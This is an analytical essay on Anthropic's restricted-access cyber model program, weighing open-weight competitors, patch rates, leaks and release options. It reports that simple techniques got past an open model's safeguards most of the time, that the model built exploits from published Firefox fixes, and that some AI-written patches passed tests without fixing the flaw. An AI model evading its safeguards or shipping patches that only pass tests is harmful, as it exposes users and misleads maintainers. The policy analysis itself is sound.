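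Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in September 2026 that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. Anthropic has a commercial reason to describe a free competitor as dangerous, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

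The head start over attackers had therefore lasted a little under five months from the launch of Project Glasswing. The first comparable model without effective safeguards arrived about three months before the earliest date in Anthropic's estimate. The estimate could still prove right about most developers, but attackers need only one good open model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes another strong Chinese model that remained well behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a comparison by the research group Epoch AI, puts even GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

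They also don't need much money. AISI estimated that one attempt at a simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models it resembled. Once a model is openly released, a vetted program does little to raise attackers' costs for that level of capability. It can still raise them for newer models, each of which gives partners another head start. But attackers can begin with any flaws the last model found that partners have not repaired.

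### How much defenders repaired

By May 22, Glasswing's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own software. Neither they nor Anthropic has published the total number fixed, but individual reports are encouraging. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Anthropic reported that one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches.

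Outsiders can measure progress only on open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. Anthropic reports flaws to the projects' maintainers and keeps a public ledger. Openwall (2026), a security project that hosts a mailing list on open-source flaws, preserved the May figures below. The November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026). A candidate is a possible flaw that Claude has identified, whether or not anyone has checked it.

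| Open-source findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) is much bleaker, counting only 217 findings marked as fixed. It reports that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates since early September but just 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that 4,866 findings had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed.

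Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains why the two counts of fixed flaws, 217 and 629, differ. The 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. Comparing either number with the 37,966 candidates is unfair, because most of the candidates have not been checked or reported. Cornelißen notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and that the ledger leaves out what partners fix in their own products.

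Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the 1,670 duplicates suggest sloppy counting more than time lost while Anthropic's reports waited. Garrity also saw them as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws in the meantime, but that does not follow.

His main complaint still holds after these corrections. Maintainers patched 532 flaws between May and November, or about 100 a month. That is about 2 percent of the remaining 4,458 reported flaws each month, a slower rate than any in the earlier table. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to fix the rest. The pace may improve, since more than half of the ledger's entries appeared after early September and many of those reports are still within the usual 90 days. Some reports are also wrong and will never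 need a patch.

The quality of the reports varies widely. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 findings, of which they confirmed 94.2 percent. Anthropic sent another 3,225 to maintainers without that check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic. He rejected 19 because they did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to decide on the other nine.

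Another maintainer had the opposite experience. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports at once about radare2, a tool for analyzing compiled programs, and finding no false positives when he tested them all. But he maintains more than a million lines of code largely alone, as a hobby, and his policy is to fix known vulnerabilities within 24 hours. Mozilla, by contrast, had more than 100 developers work on its flaws for about two months.

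Owning the code seems to matter more for getting flaws patched than having access to the best model. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its code scanner, Claude Security, customers used it with a generally available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. The companies had paid staff fixing their own code, while the open-source reports mostly went to volunteers. Funding maintainers would therefore probably get more flaws fixed than adding another 100 partners to look for them.

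Even a good patch protects users only after it reaches them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model worked backward from the fixes to build attacks that could steal files and passwords from anyone who loaded a malicious page. It succeeded against six recent Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of computing. A program that speeds up patch writing without speeding up delivery could give attackers more fixes to work from before users receive them.

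AI could help overworked maintainers by writing patches, but those patches can be faulty. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with the reduced safeguards that approved users get, on six flaws chosen for their complexity. Few of the patches blocked every known way to exploit a flaw without changing how the program behaved. Some passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. The models would probably do better on ordinary flaws, but a skilled person still has to check the patches.

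### How much reached attackers

The one well-documented leak of a restricted model is the Discord group's use of Mythos Preview. It began on the first day, but it involved only a handful of people, who reportedly used the model to build simple websites. No public evidence connects a leak from Anthropic's or OpenAI's programs to a serious attack. This is limited reassurance, because a capable thief would hide the source of his exploits and a victim rarely learns which model wrote them.

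Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he could credit to Anthropic. He takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, but a successful program would produce the same result, since its purpose was to fix flaws before anyone used them. The figure also leaves out every flaw that is still secret.

The release of GLM-5.3 almost certainly gave attackers more than the known leaks did, since Z.ai can neither monitor the copies nor withdraw them. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position in late October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people were calling "Black October". He thought the cyber risks of AI had started to materialize, but he also saw the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working.

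### Objections to restricting access

A program that favors large companies can leave small ones exposed. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai made this argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. Defenders of Glasswing can fairly reply that a repair to shared software such as Firefox protects a village library as well as a bank, provided the library installs the update. But such repairs don't help with the library's own badly configured server, or with custom software that no partner uses. Sharing findings more widely helps somewhat, and Anthropic has committed $35 million in model credits to groups that help secure open-source projects. However, credits pay for more use of the model, and maintainers mainly lack time.

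Restriction also gives a few companies and governments a great deal of power. Anthropic now holds details of thousands of unrepaired flaws in other people's software, and officials have at times chosen which companies could use the newest models. Competition between providers limits this power a little, and published admission criteria and appeals would limit it more. Anthropic's ledger is also a useful check because it contains a cryptographic hash of each finding the company has reported or plans to report. None of these checks gives the public a say in who gets access, and the objection to concentrating power this way gets stronger the longer a restriction lasts.

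A leaking program can also make people feel safer than they are. A manager who reads that partners have found 10,000 serious flaws may assume that somebody has fixed them. A bank may postpone an expensive upgrade because it believes only vetted organizations have a capability, a belief that has been out of date since late August. Providers can reduce the problem by reporting how many flaws have been fixed alongside how many have been found, and by announcing when an open model catches up. Anthropic has done both, though its announcements still tend to lead with discoveries.

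Some critics doubt that there was much to restrict. Schneier denied in June that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and Alex Stamos said much the same about the risks of Fable 5. The radare2 case is some evidence against Schneier. Its maintainer had already used OpenAI's Daybreak and fixed everything it found, and Anthropic's scanner then found another 372 flaws. But he partly credited the software around the model, so the comparison isn't purely between models. Anthropic accepts that public models could already find many flaws, but maintains that Mythos Preview was better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at turning them into exploits. If so, restricting exploit development was much easier to justify than restricting the search for flaws.

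### Other ways to release a model

A provider has at least three alternatives to vetted access, and each has its own costs.

| | What defenders get | What attackers get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | The full capability, if admitted | Whatever leaks | Most defenders have to wait |
| General release with safeguards | A filtered model for everyone | Whatever gets past the safeguards | The filters also block honest dual-use work |
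| No release | Nothing | Nothing from this provider | Competitors catch up while flaws stay open |
| Results only | Reports, alerts and patches | Any reports that leak | Repairs depend on the recipients |

General release with safeguards reaches the most defenders. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos generally, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It released Fable 5 that month with dual-use cyber work blocked. In later tests by Fasano and colleagues, the simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude's. That is encouraging, but Anthropic was testing its own product, and a determined attacker would try more than simple techniques. A successful method could also spread quickly among a very large number of users, whereas a stolen partner login affects only one account.

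Withholding a model completely makes sense only if competitors are far behind or if defenders could do little with it. Neither was true of Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had kept it to itself, GLM-5.3 would probably still have arrived in August, and Mozilla would have had 271 more flaws in its browser. The case for withholding is stronger in biology, where defenders gain less from a head start.

A provider can also run the model itself and hand over only the results, as Anthropic does when it scans open-source projects. This works well for open-source software because the code is already public. But a bank may be unwilling to send its private code to an outsider, and a red team needs to try an exploit on the live network, so a report alone isn't enough. The ledger also shows that Anthropic can produce reports much faster than volunteers can read them. It should probably send each project only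 as many as it can handle, and include a tested patch where possible.

By late 2026 Anthropic was combining these approaches, offering a filtered model to the public, scanning to open-source projects and vetted access to partners. This seems better than relying on any one approach. Most defenders can use the filtered model or the scanner, which leaves vetted access for the much smaller number who need to write exploits or run them against live systems. For that group, the provider should review each restriction whenever a comparable open-weight model appears, and drop it if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.
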